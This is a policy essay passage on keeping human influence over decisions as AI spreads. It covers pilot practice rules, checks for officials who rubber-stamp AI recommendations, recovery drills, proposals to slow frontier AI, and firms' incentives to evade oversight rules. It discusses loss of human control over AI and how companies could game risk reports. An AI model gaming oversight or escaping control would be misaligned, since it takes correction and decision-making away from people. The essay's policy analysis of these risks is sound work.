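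Aviation has the longest experience with such rules. American airliners must have at least two pilots, even though automation does most of the flying. Each pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. Since 2019, pilots have also had to practice flying by hand in a simulator, including recovering from a stall and coping with unreliable speed readings. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled a flyable aircraft, killing all 228 people on board.

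It's hard to tell how much the practice rules achieve. Flying has become much safer over the decades, but the aircraft themselves have also become safer. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. The simulator rule is a reasonable response and guarantees some practice, but the amount may not be enough. In Park, Kim and Han's simulation, people who went without AI one day a week still ended up with less than half of their original skill.

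Airlines are also an unusually favorable case. Every American airline has to follow the same rules, so none loses business by complying, and pilots share the danger with their passengers. An insurance company that made its staff assess a fifth of claims without AI would have higher costs than its rivals, and it couldn't justify them by citing a disaster as visible as a plane crash.

Keeping a person involved in a decision doesn't guarantee her any influence over it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller instead of the automatic collision warning. International rules now require pilots to follow the warning even if a controller contradicts it. This is almost certainly safer, but it means that when a collision threatens, the pilot's job is to carry out the machine's instruction.

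Approval becomes a formality much more easily in an office. In the years around the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders that wanted to seize a home through the courts often had to file a sworn statement from someone who knew the facts. One employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, which is about one a minute during normal working hours. The rule kept a human in the process, but he was checking almost nothing. It took a scandal and a $25 billion settlement with five mortgage companies in 2012 to force changes.

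A participation rule needs some way to detect officials who approve AI recommendations without reviewing them. In airport security, X-ray software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag to test whether the screener notices. An agency could do the same with AI recommendations. Suppose that auditors hide 20 bad recommendations among 1,000. An official who rejects 16 of them is reviewing the AI's work, while one who rejects only two is approving it without real review, whatever authority the law gives her. The test costs little, and one agency can start it alone. It can't detect whether the AI left out good options, so auditors would also have to show officials some of the options the AI rejected.

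Plans for taking tasks back need testing too. When ransomware disabled computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company, in March 2019, staff ran some plants by hand. In some places, retired workers came back to show them how. Hydro kept producing, though the attack cost it tens of millions of dollars. If the attack had come 20 years later, fewer people would have remembered the old methods.

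Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to plan and test how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. A bank can comply by switching to another supplier's AI, which protects it from the first supplier but leaves it just as dependent on AI. Moon and Boudreaux propose the stricter test of whether an organization could restore human decision-making. To pass, it would have to keep the necessary experts and institutional knowledge, which gets more expensive every year as people retire. A regulator could ask for a yearly drill in which staff do, say, a week's work in one department without AI. The drill would reduce output somewhat, but it would show whether the plan works in practice.

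### Measuring influence from outside

These rules can adapt to a decline only if someone records it. Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to build evaluations that test whether an AI system reduces the number of people who can settle a decision, alongside today's tests of ability and safety. They also want governments to track this for years, because each change may not look alarming on its own. In their model's end state, one minimal group can decide every question. That group could be a few people as easily as an AI, so observers would have to record who belongs to it as well as its size.

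Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking economic metrics, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Companies would have to supply most of the data, and they have reasons to say that their managers are firmly in charge. METR's work at Anthropic is an encouraging precedent for outside access, but Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies may still withhold information.

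Measurement costs less than a tax or a ban, and any country can start on its own. Delay makes it harder because nobody can collect a baseline retroactively. By itself, measurement weakens only the link in which a decline goes unnoticed.

### Slowing AI development

Slowing AI would reduce the outside pressure on every loop at once. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They want the option to slow down but don't call for a pause. They say they fear that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing alone. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good.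 He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), citing the dangers of losing control of AI, its misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, outlines a possible law. As described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. A much more capable new model could not help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed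 certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei doesn't specify the thresholds.

The required tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. They would not cover economic disruption, which Amodei listed in September, and none would measure whether a model would reduce people's leverage. The waiting period comes closest to addressing lost influence because it is meant to keep people involved in building the next model, but it would not protect the influence of voters or of workers in other jobs, such as bookkeepers.

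In an essay quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI call for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals in Congress and judge the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal agency limit how fast models' capabilities grow. The agency could also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes another bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order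 a slowdown or shutdown. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill's definition includes AI that matches human cognitive performance or could dominate people.

| Proposal | Main danger it addresses | Aimed at lost influence? |
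|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | AI progress that outruns human control | No, though it could buy time |
| Amodei's outline | Loss of control, misuse, automated AI research | Partly, inside AI companies |
| SAFE AI Act | Unsafe models, automated AI research | Partly, inside AI companies |
| MONITOR Act (approval before release) | Unsafe models | No |
| FRONTIER Act (outside evaluation) | Catastrophic risks from models | No |
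| AI Kill Switch Act | Serious incidents | No |
| Sanders–Casar ban | AI that could overpower people | Partly, by limiting how far AI can replace them |
| Jayapal's charters | Corporate power and unsafe models | Yes, among other aims |

Some critics think these plans are too weak. Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the voluntary 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour. Häggström optimistically supposes that six generations of self-improving models separate the start of the process from real danger. The waits would then add at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 under Amodei's proposed law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's reply that AI too powerful to control needs to be banned. Timing is also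 a problem for the SAFE AI Act, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Others think the plans would concentrate power. R Street, a free-market think tank, objects in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that a ban would require comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing. This would again move the burden, because citizens would depend on the state to use such powers well. The newsletter amuseonx argues more narrowly, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, that under the original FRONTIER Act new companies may run out of money while they wait for assessment if only a few licensed organizations can assess models. The strictest assessments apply only to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, so this danger looks modest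 for now. But if the rules left a country with fewer AI suppliers, each one would have more leverage over the government.

President Trump has dismissed the calls for a slowdown. The Associated Press expects legislation to be hard to pass even after Democrats take over Congress in January (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Companies can slow down on their own, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But if a competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half of the lead and slows the frontier by six weeks at most.

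The earlier a slowdown comes, the smaller it can be and still stop human influence from collapsing. In the invented model of public resistance, influence holds at 60 under pressure of 4.8 points a year but eventually falls to zero under pressure of 6. If the pressure has just risen to 6, people have about 19 years before their influence falls from 60 to 40. Within that time, they can recover by reducing the pressure by a fifth, back to 4.8. Afterward, the same reduction only delays the collapse, and once influence is down to 30, the pressure has to fall below 4.2 for it to recover. The years are invented, but the pattern is general. The time gained by a slowdown is wasted unless people use it to build something, such as a fund, a participation rule or a baseline.

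### The incentive to evade

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. They warn that the more value people give up by keeping a limit, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

Suppose a firm that breaks a rule requiring human participation has a 20% chance of paying a $5 million fine, an expected penalty of $1 million. While human review costs the firm $500,000 a year, obeying is cheaper. If AI improves until keeping people involved costs $3 million in lost output, the firm saves money by breaking the rule. To keep the rule effective as AI gets better, regulators have to raise fines or inspect more often.

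The AI Kill Switch Act sets penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but a fixed fine deters a company less as its revenue grows. A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $14 million a day, so it couldn't afford to defy an order for long. For a company ten times as large, the maximum fine is about 15% of daily revenue. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents in structured tests. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill followed a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face that began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, with a model OpenAI hadn't released.

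Zvi Mowshowitz sees the same weakness in Amodei's plan. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could game its risk reports if it wanted to, and that AI companies haven't given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei himself says that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

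Countries face a version of this problem that fines can't solve. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their people influential, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Suppose two countries with equal economies could both grow by 6% a year, but one accepts 3% to keep people in charge. After about 24 years, its economy would be half the size of the other's, and its citizens would have kept their say over a country with less influence in the world.

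The danger is smaller for rules that apply based on where the customer is. A token tax, or a requirement that people review decisions about a country's own residents, binds foreign and domestic companies alike, so a company can't escape it by moving abroad. The EU used the size of its market to impose its privacy law on American firms. But when European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs, so Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that countries adopt token taxes in groups. A group of large markets could protect the jobs of its human caseworkers and doctors in this way, even if AI did the same work more cheaply elsewhere. This wouldn't work for soldiers, because a rival's army doesn't need access to the group's market.
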